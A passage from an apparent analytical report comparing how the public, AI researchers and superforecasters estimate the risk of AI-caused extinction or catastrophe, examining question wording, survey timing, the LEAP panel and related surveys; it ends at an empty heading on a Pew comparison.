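The public goes from three times the researchers' figure to two-thirds of the experts' figure, and from about 39 times the superforecasters' figure to about five times. Logarithms are a convenient way to compare such ratios, because they treat every doubling as a step of the same size. The base-10 logarithm is 1 for a tenfold gap and 2 for a hundredfold gap. For the public and the superforecasters, the steps are:

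- separate studies: log(15 / 0.38) = log(39.5) = 1.60
- XPT, after debates: log(2 / 0.38) = log(5.26) = 0.72
- share of the gap that disappears: (1.60 − 0.72) / 1.60 = 0.55, or 55 percent.

In percentage points, the same gap shrinks from 14.6 to 1.6, or by 89 percent. Ratios are better for comparing very small probabilities, but percentage points are more useful for estimating expected deaths, which means multiplying the probability by the number of lives at stake.

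The superforecasters' median is 0.38 percent both times, so on either scale the whole reduction in the gap comes from the public's median falling from 15 to 2 percent. Matching the wording reduced the gap only if the change in wording caused that fall.

### Why did one public say 15 percent and another 2?

The two questions were already very similar. Both asked for a percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and both surveys recruited through Prolific. The XPT also counted a fall in the population to below 5,000 as extinction, and this slightly broader definition should have led to higher answers.

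In practice, the threshold may have lowered the estimates. Some people probably use "extinction" loosely for the collapse of civilisation, and a limit of 5,000 survivors makes clear that a collapse doesn't count. The graduates in the XPT's public survey also gave estimates for 2030 and 2050, while Rethink Priorities asked only about 2100. Someone who has just written 0.001 percent for 2030 may hesitate to write 15 percent for 2100. Nobody seems to have tested either effect.

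The difference in education could matter too, but it would have to be very large to explain the fall by itself. Graduates make up a little over a third of US adults, say 35 percent. If a quarter of them would have answered 15 percent or more, which is compatible with a median of 2 percent, those graduates would account for about 9 percent of all adults. For the national median to reach 15 percent, non-graduates who answered that high would have to make up another 41 percent of adults, or 63 percent of all non-graduates. Non-graduates would then be two and a half times as likely as graduates to answer 15 percent or more.

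The July 2018 survey of Americans also counts against education as the main explanation. Its median for extinction from any cause within 100 years was 5 percent, the same as the XPT graduates' median for 2100. If having a degree lowered people's answers several-fold, the 2018 median should have been higher, unless that sample was also unusually well educated, as online samples often are. A year after the graduates answered, the median for AI alone was 15 percent, three times either of those medians for extinction from any cause.

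This suggests that the difference is due to when the surveys were run. The graduates answered before ChatGPT was released, and the Rethink Priorities sample answered six months after. ChatGPT was probably many people's first direct experience of a capable AI system, and public warnings about extinction followed within months.

AI researchers didn't react in the same way. Grace and colleagues asked researchers the same two extinction questions in 2022 and about fourteen months later, before and after ChatGPT's release, and both medians stayed the same. But researchers had been working with such systems for years, so they had less reason to be surprised. The evidence that the survey date affected the public's answers is therefore indirect.

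The respondents in June 2023 also saw the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement about extinction, probably before they gave their estimates. Two later studies make it seem unlikely that this sentence accounts for most of a 13-point difference. At the Harvard event described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, about an hour of talk, discussion and audience questions raised the mean estimate by 6 points. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before the event, it rose by 12 points.

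The other study, AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, is a casual 2024 poll of about 570 Americans in four rounds, with 500 of them in the main one. Respondents estimated how likely very advanced AI, if humanity developed it, was to cause humanity "to go extinct or be substantially disempowered". They then read one of eleven short arguments and estimated again. In the main round, 65 percent repeated their first answer, 20 percent raised it and 15 percent lowered it. The mean estimate rose by about 1.3 points.

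Both studies asked the same people twice, and people may stick to their first answer. A statement shown before that answer could have a larger effect, but the effect would have to be much larger to explain the difference between 2 and 15 percent.

Before reading any argument, respondents to the AI Impacts poll gave a median of 11 percent and a mean of 24 percent, not far from Rethink Priorities' 15 and 26. So two American samples polled after ChatGPT's release gave fairly similar answers, one of them without seeing the statement. The comparison is rough because AI Impacts set no time limit, counted disempowerment as well as extinction, and told people to assume that very advanced AI would exist.

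The date therefore looks like the best single explanation for the fall from 15 to 2, though education, the statement and the extra dates may have added to it. The question's wording probably contributed little. This judgment rests on scattered evidence, since no study has asked the public the XPT question again in its original form.

### Changing one feature at a time

Some studies compared answers to versions of a question that differed in one feature or little more. Studies that assign the versions at random give the strongest evidence, because the groups should otherwise be alike.

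| Change | Respondents | Result without the change | Result with the change | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adding a 100-year limit | AI researchers, 2023 | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | Median 5%, mean 14.4% | Random groups |
| Naming loss of control as the cause | AI researchers, 2023 | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | Median 10%, mean 19.4% | Random groups |
| Asking again after ChatGPT's release | AI researchers, 2022 and 2023 | Median 5%, mean 15.7% | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | Separate surveys |
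| Holding an hour-long event on AI risk | 89 people at Harvard, 2026 | Mean 50.5% | Mean 56.9% | Same people twice |
| Asking for "1 in X" after ten examples | College graduates | Median 2% | Median 1 in 30 million | Same people twice |

The largest effect on a median in the random comparisons is a factor of two, while the fall from 15 to 2 percent is a factor of 7.5. If wording were responsible, a slight change to the question would have affected the public much more than changing the cause it named affected researchers. That isn't impossible, since the public's answers fell 600,000-fold in the "1 in X" survey, but much more than the wording changed there.

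Time horizons can matter even though the time limit had a small effect. The XPT's superforecasters gave 0.0001 percent for 2030 and 0.38 percent for 2100, a 3,800-fold difference. They saw all the dates together, which made the contrast obvious, whereas each ESPAI respondent saw only one version of the extinction question and may hardly have noticed whether it had a limit.

Small changes in wording can also greatly change researchers' answers. Grace and colleagues asked one group when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and another group when the same would be true of every occupation. The first group put a 50 percent chance at 2047, and the second at 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the answers should have been much closer. However, the occupations question also came after several questions about particular jobs, and only the tasks question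 told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

The researchers were asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, and some received a definition with an extra example about reducing bias. This change also had no detectable effect on their answers. It is hard to tell in advance which changes will matter, so even questions that look nearly identical need testing.

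Question order is a good candidate for such a test. According to AI Impacts, half of ESPAI's respondents answered questions about everyday risks before the survey mentioned extinction. If thinking about ordinary harms makes extinction seem more or less likely, the two halves should give different estimates of extinction risk. No such comparison seems to have been published, though the answers already exist.

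The 2024 poll offers weaker evidence on how the information people see affects their estimates. In its first round, each argument came with counterarguments. Of the 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments in later rounds, estimates rose slightly on average. The rounds ran one after another with different people, so this wasn't a randomised test, but the change of direction is what one would expect if people took the counterarguments seriously.

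The argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising estimates. It told respondents that experts gave extinction a substantial probability, with 5 percent as an example. Anyone whose first estimate was higher had a reason to lower it, since the experts seemed less worried than they were. A statement of concern without a number, like the one Rethink Priorities showed, wouldn't have this effect.

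Numbers in the news could raise people's answers in the same way. In September 2026 Axios reported that millions of people had just discovered researchers' estimates of 10 percent, 20 percent and sometimes far higher. If a pollster repeated the XPT question now, many respondents would have such figures in mind, and any rise since 2022 might partly reflect them.

The poll also gives reason not to read too much into any one person's percentage. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 for how compelling it was, then lowered their estimate from 26 percent to 0. A control argument, which said only that AI might contribute a lot to making music, was among the three that people found most compelling. Respondents who clicked on a range gave much lower first estimates than those who typed a number or used a slider, perhaps because the ranges included "under 1 percent" and "1 to 5 percent". The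 Harvard survey's ranges were mostly high, so they may have raised estimates.

### The public and AI researchers

When the wording is matched, the public's estimate is no longer clearly higher than AI researchers', but it isn't clearly lower either. In the XPT, the public's figure was 2 percent and the AI experts' was 3 percent. But with only 29 experts, the median for AI experts in general could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 to 9 percent. The public's figure could therefore be anywhere from about a fifth of the experts' to almost three times as high, and the upper end is close to the ratio from the separate studies.

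The 2024 poll gives a second comparison, using the same event as ESPAI, extinction or substantial disempowerment. The public respondents' median was 11 percent, a little over twice the researchers' 5 percent. The means were proportionally closer, at 24 and 16.2 percent. The public respondents had to assume that very advanced AI would be developed, which should raise their answers. But the researchers had to make a similar assumption in ESPAI's question about long-run effects, and their median there was also 5 percent.

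A commenter at AI Impacts doubted that the typical person polled really expects about a 1 in 9 chance of extinction, because the world would look quite different if they did. This is a fair reason to distrust the level of the public's answers, but a weaker reason to distrust the comparison with researchers, since most researchers who answer 5 percent also carry on with ordinary careers in AI.

Only the XPT supports the claim that the public is less worried than the experts, and there the public's estimate is somewhat lower. In the other comparison, the public's estimate is about twice the researchers'. The public and the experts probably differ by much less than a factor of ten, and the evidence doesn't show which group is more worried.

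### The public and superforecasters

Superforecasters gave lower percentages than the public whether or not the wording matched, so wording can't explain the whole gap. But the 55 percent reduction depends on the fivefold ratio, which comes from a single 2022 survey of graduates.

The 39-fold ratio compares a public that had seen ChatGPT with superforecasters who hadn't, which matters if the public's answers rose after its release. For the ratio to stay at about five with the 2023 public, the superforecasters' median would have had to rise from 0.38 to about 2.9 percent. Nobody asked the superforecasters in June 2023, so the true ratio then could have been anywhere from about 5 to about 39. Even the finding that the public gave higher estimates than the superforecasters is secure only for answers in percentages.

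### AI researchers and superforecasters

Matching the wording hardly changed the gap between researchers and superforecasters. The ratio between their estimates was 13 in separate studies and 12 in the XPT before participants debated. It fell to about 8 only during the tournament, while the wording stayed the same.

The similarity of 13 and 12 may be partly a coincidence. ESPAI counted disempowerment and, in its best-known version, set no time limit. Both should raise the researchers' answers relative to the XPT's. But many of the XPT's experts had ties to effective altruism, and the group may have been more worried than typical AI researchers. The differences in wording and respondents could roughly cancel out. The eightfold and twelvefold ratios both depend on the same 29 experts.

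A later Forecasting Research Institute project, which Karger described in an interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, suggests that the size of the gap also depends on which question the groups share. The institute brought together 22 people who were either concerned or sceptical about AI risk. The concerned group put the risk by 2100 at 25 percent and the sceptics at 0.1 percent, a 250-fold difference. When asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years, including AI causing extinction or killing at least half of humanity while greatly reducing wellbeing, the concerned group gave 40 percent and the sceptics 30 percent.

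Both comparisons were matched, because both groups answered the same questions each time. When the question covered a broader event and a longer period, the sceptics' figure was 300 times as high and the concerned group's only 1.6 times as high, so the gap almost disappeared. The institute changed the event and the period together, so it is unclear which change mattered more, though Karger thinks much of the disagreement is about timing. There were only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so the exact numbers don't apply to other groups.

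If the XPT's superforecasters think like these sceptics, they might give a much higher number for ESPAI's question than the 0.38 percent they gave for extinction by 2100, because ESPAI's question has no deadline and includes disempowerment. Their answer could even be close to the researchers' 5 percent. No study seems to have put that question to superforecasters.

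## What did the three groups say about AI catastrophe in 2026?

The newest risk forecasts from all three groups come from LEAP's ninth round, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The largest disaster in that round was one that kills more than 10 percent of the people alive, so the answers can't directly update the XPT's extinction figures. But all three groups answered long after ChatGPT's release. On a much smaller AI disaster, the public was the least worried group and the superforecasters were the most worried.

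### The panel

LEAP began in June 2025 as a three-year project, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. About once a month, panelists receive five or six forecasting questions with background data and written rules for deciding the outcome. Murphy and colleagues pay experts about $167 per survey, superforecasters $83 and members of the public $8, plus prizes for accurate forecasts and good explanations. Because LEAP surveys the same people each time, a change in a group's forecasts is more likely to mean that people changed their minds than that different people answered. However, the number of experts who finished a survey fell by 23 percent between the first and second rounds and by 4 percent between the second and third.

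LEAP's organisers looked for experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult. They invited much-cited computer scientists, researchers with top-rated conference papers, leading economists, staff of AI companies and researchers at think tanks. Twelve panelists had appeared on *TIME* magazine's lists of the 100 most influential people in AI. LEAP's experts are therefore more prominent than ESPAI's respondents, but a much smaller share of them work directly on AI. Staff of the top AI companies made up 18 percent of the people invited but only 8 percent of those who responded.

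The public sample came from CloudResearch Connect, another website for paid surveys. The institute invited about 2,600 people who had worked hard on its earlier projects, some of which had lasted several weeks. It then looked for more Republicans over 50 and more people with only a high school education, because too few from either group had joined.

Murphy and colleagues correct the remaining imbalances with a method called raking. If people with only a high-school education make up 20 percent of a sample but 40 percent of the population, each of their answers counts double. That may upset the balance of ages or parties, so a computer adjusts one trait after another and repeats the cycle until all of them match the population. LEAP matches its public sample to US figures for age, gender, race, income, education and party. The weights make this sample much broader than the XPT's college graduates,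 though its members are still unusually keen forecasters. Murphy and colleagues also weight the experts' answers, but not the superforecasters'.

### Catastrophe under slow and rapid AI progress

The institute asked panelists for the probability that AI would directly cause a catastrophe by 2030, 2050 and 2100, once assuming slow AI progress up to 2030 and once assuming rapid progress. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The experts also gave forecasts with no assumption about progress, which appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

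| Expert median for a catastrophe caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| With no assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress multiplies the experts' median by about 12 for 2030 and by 5 for the two later dates. In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first.

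The experts expected the speed of AI progress to matter much less for ordinary harm. Their median forecast was that Americans will report $46 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2031 if progress is slow and $70 billion, about 50% more, if it is rapid.

Even the 10 percent for rapid progress is lower than the unconditional 12 percent that the XPT's AI experts gave in 2022 for a catastrophe by 2100. This doesn't show that AI specialists have become less worried, because LEAP's experts include many economists and policy researchers, and LEAP gives less weight to people with ties to effective altruism, who were numerous among the XPT's experts.

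LEAP also shows more clearly than the XPT how much of the total risk experts attribute to AI, because the same people forecast the risk from AI and from all causes. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated the ratio of the two for each person, then took the median. The median expert attributed about 67 percent of the risk of a catastrophe this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30 percent if it is slow.

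The median for a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was 10 percent with no assumption about the pace of progress and 15 percent with rapid progress. Subtracting the AI figures leaves 5 percentage points for other causes in both cases. Medians can't strictly be subtracted this way, and some experts thought AI would be involved in nearly every kind of catastrophe. Still, these figures don't suggest that experts expect rapid progress to make the world much safer from other dangers, for example through better vaccines.

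All three groups were asked the catastrophe questions, but the institute's summary gives medians only for the experts. It therefore doesn't show whether the public is more worried about a catastrophe than the superforecasters are, as the graduates were about extinction in the XPT.

### From conditional forecasts to an overall risk

The forecasts for slow and rapid progress are conditional, so the experts' 10 percent would be their overall estimate only if they were certain of rapid progress. Anyone else has to combine the scenarios, weighting the risk in each by its probability:

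overall risk = P(slow) × risk if slow + P(moderate) × risk if moderate + P(rapid) × risk if rapid

LEAP has a moderate scenario between the other two. Suppose an expert gives the three scenarios probabilities of 30, 50 and 20 percent, and puts the risk of a catastrophe by 2100 in those scenarios at 2, 4 and 10 percent. The overall risk is 0.6 + 2 + 2 = 4.6 percent, less than half the figure for rapid progress. A headline giving 10 percent as the experts' estimate would double their actual median of 5 percent.

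The same formula gives a rough limit on how likely the experts think rapid progress is. If moderate progress is at least as dangerous as slow progress, the probability of rapid progress can't be higher than

(overall risk − risk if slow) / (risk if rapid − risk if slow).

The limit is (5 − 2) / (10 − 2), or about 38 percent, for 2100, 25 percent for 2050 and about 24 percent for 2030. A single consistent expert with these forecasts would have to meet all three limits, so they would give rapid progress at most about a 24 percent chance. But each median may belong to a different person, so this only checks whether the published numbers are plausible together.

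The difference in risk between the scenarios may also not be due to speed alone. The institute writes that moving from the slow world to the rapid one implies a fivefold increase in risk. But an expert who imagines rapid progress may also imagine careless companies and governments that choose not to interfere, which would be dangerous at any speed. Elsewhere in the summary, the institute says more cautiously that the scenarios "partially identify" the added risk. Checking the forecasts won't resolve this, because at most one of the scenarios will happen.

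The slow scenario also assumes some AI progress. In the description panelists read in 2025, household robots could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by the end of 2030. One critic considered this far too ambitious for the lowest of three options. Panelists had to choose the best match, so anyone who expected even less progress still had to choose "slow". If they read the ninth round's scenario the same way, the 2 percent covers worlds with quite different amounts of AI progress.

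### A vote share reported as a probability

To turn the conditional forecasts into an overall risk, a reader needs to know how likely the experts think each scenario is. For the first LEAP paper, the organisers asked experts "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for the actual level of progress. The average expert's answer was 23 percent for rapid progress and 28 percent for slow progress. Murphy and colleagues described these figures in November 2025 as the chances of each scenario, but they are predicted shares of panelists rather than probabilities.

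The mistake is easy to miss because both answers are percentages that add up to 100 across the scenarios, but they differ in the same way that a candidate's share of the vote in a poll differs from their chance of winning.

titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, set out how far the two could differ. The following example uses numbers from that post. Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress has a 23 percent chance. They expect 90 percent of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20 percent to choose it mistakenly if it doesn't. The average share they expect is

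0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20 = 36 percent.

This panelist should therefore answer 36, even though they believe 23. The average of 36 is the best answer because LEAP penalises the squared error. If it penalised the size of the error without squaring it, the best answer would be 20, the result the panelist considers most likely. Few people would work this out during a survey.

A footnote in the paper gave a third version, describing the question as asking for the probability that panelists would choose a scenario. This is a probability, but it mixes a belief about AI with a belief about the panel's judgment. titotal argued that if the researchers could confuse three versions of the question, many respondents probably had too. The question ran to three and a half pages, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, with no reminder at the end of what to estimate. One superforecaster who had taken part said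 he had misread it.

Karger and his colleagues accepted the correction and changed the text in three places. The paper now says that the average expert thinks 23 percent of LEAP panelists will choose the rapid scenario. But they defended the design, arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was "rapid", so nobody can objectively score a forecast of that, while anyone can count the panel's votes. Karger also pointed out that the paper's five main findings each rested on several pieces of evidence, so one question had little effect on them.

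He is right about the main findings, but the new wording can't fix the answers. Some people probably predicted votes while others gave their own probability of rapid progress, and the data don't show who did which. The 23 percent happens to be close to the 24 percent limit calculated above, but that doesn't justify using it as the probability of rapid progress.

titotal suggested asking directly for the probability of each scenario and then adding a question that the organisers could score. In the eighth round, the institute used a clearer version of its method for artificial general intelligence. It asked for the probability that more than half of LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that such AI existed, and the median expert said 80 percent. The organisers can check this by counting votes, and the answer really is a probability. It still combines two beliefs, since a panelist may expect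 the technology to arrive but doubt that colleagues will recognise it.

The 2025 error weakens the comparison between groups, because identically worded questions only match if people understand them in the same way. If experts followed the instructions and the public gave its own probabilities, the two groups could have given different numbers while agreeing about AI.

### When the public is the least worried

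In the ninth round, the institute also asked about a much smaller disaster, an event driven by AI that killed at least 50 people or caused at least $100 billion in damage. The median probability given for such an event by the end of 2050 was 70 percent among superforecasters, 62 percent among experts and 35 percent among the public.

The superforecasters and the experts both thought that such an event, if it happened, had a 25 percent chance of coming by 2031 and a 50 percent chance of coming by 2035. Multiplying the superforecasters' medians gives roughly a 35 percent chance of an event by 2035, the same figure the public gave for 2050.

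This order is the opposite of what opinion polls suggest, and it differs from the XPT, where the superforecasters gave the lowest estimates for extinction. One probable reason is that the public expects slower AI progress. In the eighth round, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI model would succeed 80 percent of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median answer was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public, the same order as on the harm event. People who expect weaker AI have less reason to expect it to run power grids or weapons, where a failure could kill many people. But even 2037 is 13 years before the deadline, so the expectation of slower progress is unlikely to explain the whole difference between 35 and 70 percent.

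In the same round, 42 percent of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years, compared with 58 percent of experts and 70 percent of superforecasters. General optimism about AI therefore doesn't explain the difference between the groups, since superforecasters were the most optimistic and also the most confident that AI would cause a deadly or very expensive accident. People can hold both views, just as they can think cars are beneficial and still expect fatal crashes. This shows why a poll about concern can rank the groups differently from a question about probability.

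The groups may also have had different events in mind. In its written forecasts, the panel most often mentioned AI errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks, followed by military systems. It mentioned transport accidents and deliberate misuse by people less often. Someone who thinks of an AI disaster as AI systems turning on humans will give a much lower estimate than someone who counts a software fault that shuts down a country's payment system. An event that causes $100 billion in damage qualifies even if nobody dies. Superforecasters are probably quicker to notice how many events would qualify.

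Alternatively, the public may adjust its estimates too little when the size of the disaster changes. In the XPT, superforecasters put AI extinction by 2050 at 0.03 percent, and LEAP's superforecasters put the harm event by the same year at 70 percent, more than 2,000 times as high. The public's answers were 1 and 35 percent, a 35-fold difference. If people with little practice in forecasting avoid both very small and very large percentages, they will look alarmed about the rarest disasters and relaxed about the most likely ones. The two surveys asked different people four years apart, so this comparison is only suggestive. Asking one public sample about disasters of several sizes, from 50 deaths to extinction, would be a better test.

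Carelessness is a weaker explanation. Murphy and colleagues compared members of the public who had forecast accurately in other studies with those who had forecast badly, and neither group systematically expected more AI progress than the other. This suggests that the public's lower forecasts of AI progress aren't just the result of people rushing, though the analysis covered LEAP's first three rounds, not the harm event.

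A catastrophe also requires about 16 million times as many deaths as a harm event, which requires 50. The experts' median probabilities for 2050 were 62 percent for a harm event and 2 percent for a catastrophe, so a person can expect a serious AI accident and still consider a global catastrophe unlikely. Some panelists thought a harm event could help prevent a catastrophe, because it might lead governments to act. The experts and superforecasters gave a 50 percent chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

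Other studies use "catastrophic" for events much closer to LEAP's harm event. *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a study of 272 AI experts, used it for more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses or "civilizational-scale intangible impacts". Its experts gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, while LEAP's experts gave all AI catastrophes together a 0.3 percent chance by 2030. Differences between the participants may explain some of this gap, but the definitions must explain most of it, since LEAP's definition excludes purely financial losses.

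### Later rounds and forecasts by AI models

LEAP's tenth round ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026 and covered the possible benefits of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expected US life expectancy in 2100 to be 95 years after rapid progress and 85 after slow progress. The same panel had just said that rapid progress would make a catastrophe five times as likely, so the experts' higher risk estimates for rapid progress don't mean that they would prefer slow progress. LEAP doesn't seem to have asked about human extinction in this or any earlier round.

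In September 2026, the institute began publishing risk forecasts by four leading AI models. Their median probability of an AI catastrophe was 0.47 percent by 2030, 6 percent by 2050 and 12.3 percent by 2100. The medians for the two later dates are between two and three times the LEAP experts' estimates on a similar question. The individual models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5 to 7.5 percent, so the median depends heavily on which models the institute includes.

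The announcement of these forecasts contrasts the LEAP experts with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. It attributes to him a 25 percent estimate of human extinction within the next few decades, and sets this beside the experts' 2 percent estimate of a catastrophe by 2050. If Amodei did mean extinction, his estimate for a catastrophe should be at least as high, and the real disagreement could be larger than the two numbers suggest. But the 25 percent is also known as his "p(doom)", a loose term that can include outcomes less final than extinction. If he meant it in that sense, comparing the two numbers would reveal little about the size of the disagreement.

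## Do researchers and the public agree on other questions about AI?

In the XPT, AI experts and the public gave similar estimates of extinction risk, but only 29 AI experts answered. Three larger surveys from 2024 compare researchers' and the public's views on other questions about AI. The two groups worried about many of the same harms and made similar forecasts about whether AI will become conscious, but researchers expected far more benefits.

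### The same harms, but different benefits

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, analysed answers from 4,260 AI researchers in 92 countries. The University College London (UCL) team ran the survey in June and July 2024 and reused several questions from surveys of the UK public. Most of the comparisons below use a survey by the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) of 12,511 adults in Great Britain, carried out between July and October 2023. Tech Brew (2025) published the more detailed percentages for researchers.

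| Answer | AI researchers, 2024 | British public, 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI has more benefits than risks | 54% | 14% |
| Benefits and risks are about equal | 33% | 43% |
| AI has more risks than benefits | 9% | 28% |
| AI could make it harder to spot fake news | 77% | 68% |
| AI could use personal data without consent | 65% | 72% |
| AI could increase cybercrime | 59% | 60% |
| AI could not have a positive impact | Under 1% | 36% |

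Researchers and the public chose the same three harms most often, though in a different order. The public was three times as likely as researchers to say that the risks of AI outweigh the benefits. The gap may be wider, because 16 percent of the public answered "don't know". Among members of the public who gave an opinion, about a third thought the risks were greater.

The difference seems to come mainly from how the two groups view the benefits. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a separate study, by Bao, Calice and Brossard, in which 41 percent of AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21 percent of the public. People who see both can worry about every harm on a list and still say that the benefits are at least as large as the risks.

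Differences in wording exaggerate the gap on benefits, however. The ONS asked how AI could affect "your life", while the UCL team asked about "people's lives". Some of the 36 percent told the ONS that they were retired or didn't use computers, and may still have expected AI to help other people. Education also matters, since only 20 percent of British adults with a degree saw no possible benefit for themselves, compared with 43 percent of those without one.

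The samples also differ in country and year. Country probably matters little, since researchers working in the UK answered much like researchers elsewhere. The effect of timing is harder to judge, because the public answered nine months to a year before the researchers and AI was changing quickly.

### Is a person's greatest worry the same as the most probable disaster?

O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let people answer in their own words, deliberately not asking for probabilities. They criticise ESPAI for treating researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and write that its approach "sheds very little light on diversity or uncertainty among AI researchers".

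One member of the team read the 3,718 answers and sorted them into about 50 categories, assigning up to three to each answer. Malicious use was the most common at 11 percent, followed by misuse at 10 percent, misinformation at 9 percent and jobs at 7 percent. Only 3 percent named existential risk, which the team concludes is far less important to researchers than media coverage suggests.

The 3 percent is a share of people, while ESPAI's median of 5 percent is a probability, so the two figures are compatible. If every researcher gave extinction a 5 percent chance but worried most about misinformation, which they thought AI was certain to spread, the median would be 5 percent and nobody would name extinction as their greatest worry. Conversely, someone who puts extinction at 1 percent may still worry about it most, because so much is at stake.

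The 3 percent figure for existential risk leaves out some closely related worries. Alignment and control, meaning whether AI systems will do what people want, came up in 4 percent of answers, advanced AI in 2 percent, general fears about safety in 1.6 percent and disempowerment in 1 percent. Together with existential risk, these make up at most 12 percent of answers, and probably less, since one answer could fall into several categories. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (Karanam), the team member who did most of the sorting accepts that the 3 percent figure "doesn't tell the full story". But combining categories also raises the totals for other worries. Nearly 25 percent of answers mentioned some form of misuse, overuse or uncritical use.

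There is still some tension between the two surveys. A 5 percent chance of killing eight billion people is 400 million expected deaths, so a researcher who took that number literally would have a strong reason to name extinction first. On each of ESPAI's three extinction questions, at least 41 percent of researchers gave a probability of 10 percent or more. If the UCL respondents held the same views, at least three in ten of them thought the probability was that high but named an unrelated worry. Perhaps they were thinking of disempowerment or a distant future, or perhaps they didn't take their own numbers very seriously.

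The UCL team's objection is stronger as a criticism of how surveys prompt respondents. People asked for the probability of extinction will give a number even if they would never have raised the subject themselves. Many of ESPAI's respondents had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines before, so they probably made up their number on the spot.

Prompting also affects how often researchers name ordinary worries. In the UCL team's survey, 77 percent chose misinformation from a list of harms, but only 9 percent mentioned it in their own words. The gap is partly because the list allowed several choices. Even so, the 3 percent for existential risk should be compared with the 9 percent for misinformation, not with a probability from another survey.

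Researchers' answers to ESPAI's probability questions varied enormously, but headlines that quote only the median hide this disagreement. Unlike the open question, a probability question can't reveal that a researcher cares more about something other than the risk it asks about.

### The reply from ESPAI's lead author

In AI Impacts' FAQ, Katja Grace argues that ESPAI used better methods than the UCL survey. She was responding to the survey's first report, the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025). ESPAI's response rate was 15 percent, compared with 4 percent for the UCL survey. She adds that the UCL team didn't appear to report any attempt to reduce or measure nonresponse bias, that its choice of whom to survey wasn't transparent, and that it apparently excluded 20 percent of completed surveys.

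The 2026 paper answers some of this. The team collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted AI papers to an online archive since 2020, and invited 99,516 of them at random. The team analysed only completed surveys from people who had ticked a consent box, which may explain the missing fifth. The paper's response rate of 7.6 percent counts everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 people analysed are about 4 percent of those invited, as Grace says.

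Her criticism of the response rate is therefore fair. The UCL team did not pay respondents, while ESPAI offered $50, and unpaid respondents are more likely to care about the subject. This could make existential risk either more or less common among the answers. The team also surveyed researchers from other sciences who use AI as a tool, and they may think less about its distant future than the authors ESPAI surveyed.

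Grace also defends asking for forecasts. Governments already rely on guesses about the future of AI when they decide how strictly to regulate it, and she thinks rough estimates from well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. The estimates also disprove the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried. She agrees that they are unreliable as forecasts. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because both treat researchers' answers mainly as evidence of what researchers think.

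### Forecasts of subjective experience in AI

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* compares the two groups much more closely, since 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults answered the same questions in May 2024. The researchers came from the list of authors that ESPAI had used. The survey defined subjective experience in an AI system as perceiving and feeling things, such as sounds or pain, from its own point of view. The table shows only the answers of people who gave percentages.

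| Median probability that such an AI system exists | AI researchers | US public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At the time of the survey | 1% | 5% |
| By 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| By 2100 | 70% | 60% |

Among the people who named years instead, the median year for an even chance was 2050 in both groups.

To test for a difference between the groups, the study fitted a curve to each person's answers and found the year at which it reached 50 percent. It then ranked everyone by that year and checked whether one group tended to come earlier in the ranking. This comparison, a Wilcoxon rank sum test, gave a p-value of 0.383, which means that if the two groups had the same views, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 38 percent of the time. The test found no good evidence of a difference. That doesn't prove the groups agree, but with about 1,400 respondents, a large gap would probably have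 shown up.

In the same survey, however, researchers and the public differed on the probability that AI will never have subjective experience. The median was 10 percent among researchers and 25 percent among the public, and the means were 29 and 37 percent. Researchers were also less likely to think that AI already has such experience, at 1 percent compared with the public's 5 percent. That gap is only four percentage points, but the public's figure is five times the researchers', about the same ratio as between the public and the superforecasters on extinction.

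The public and researchers made similar forecasts but differed on policy. Forty-one percent of the public agreed that developers should never choose to build AI with subjective experience, compared with 17 percent of researchers. Two-thirds of the public wanted governments to regulate such systems immediately, but researchers were evenly split. Fifty-nine percent of the public and 46 percent of researchers thought these systems would be more dangerous to humanity than other AI.

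### Pew's comparison of experts and the public

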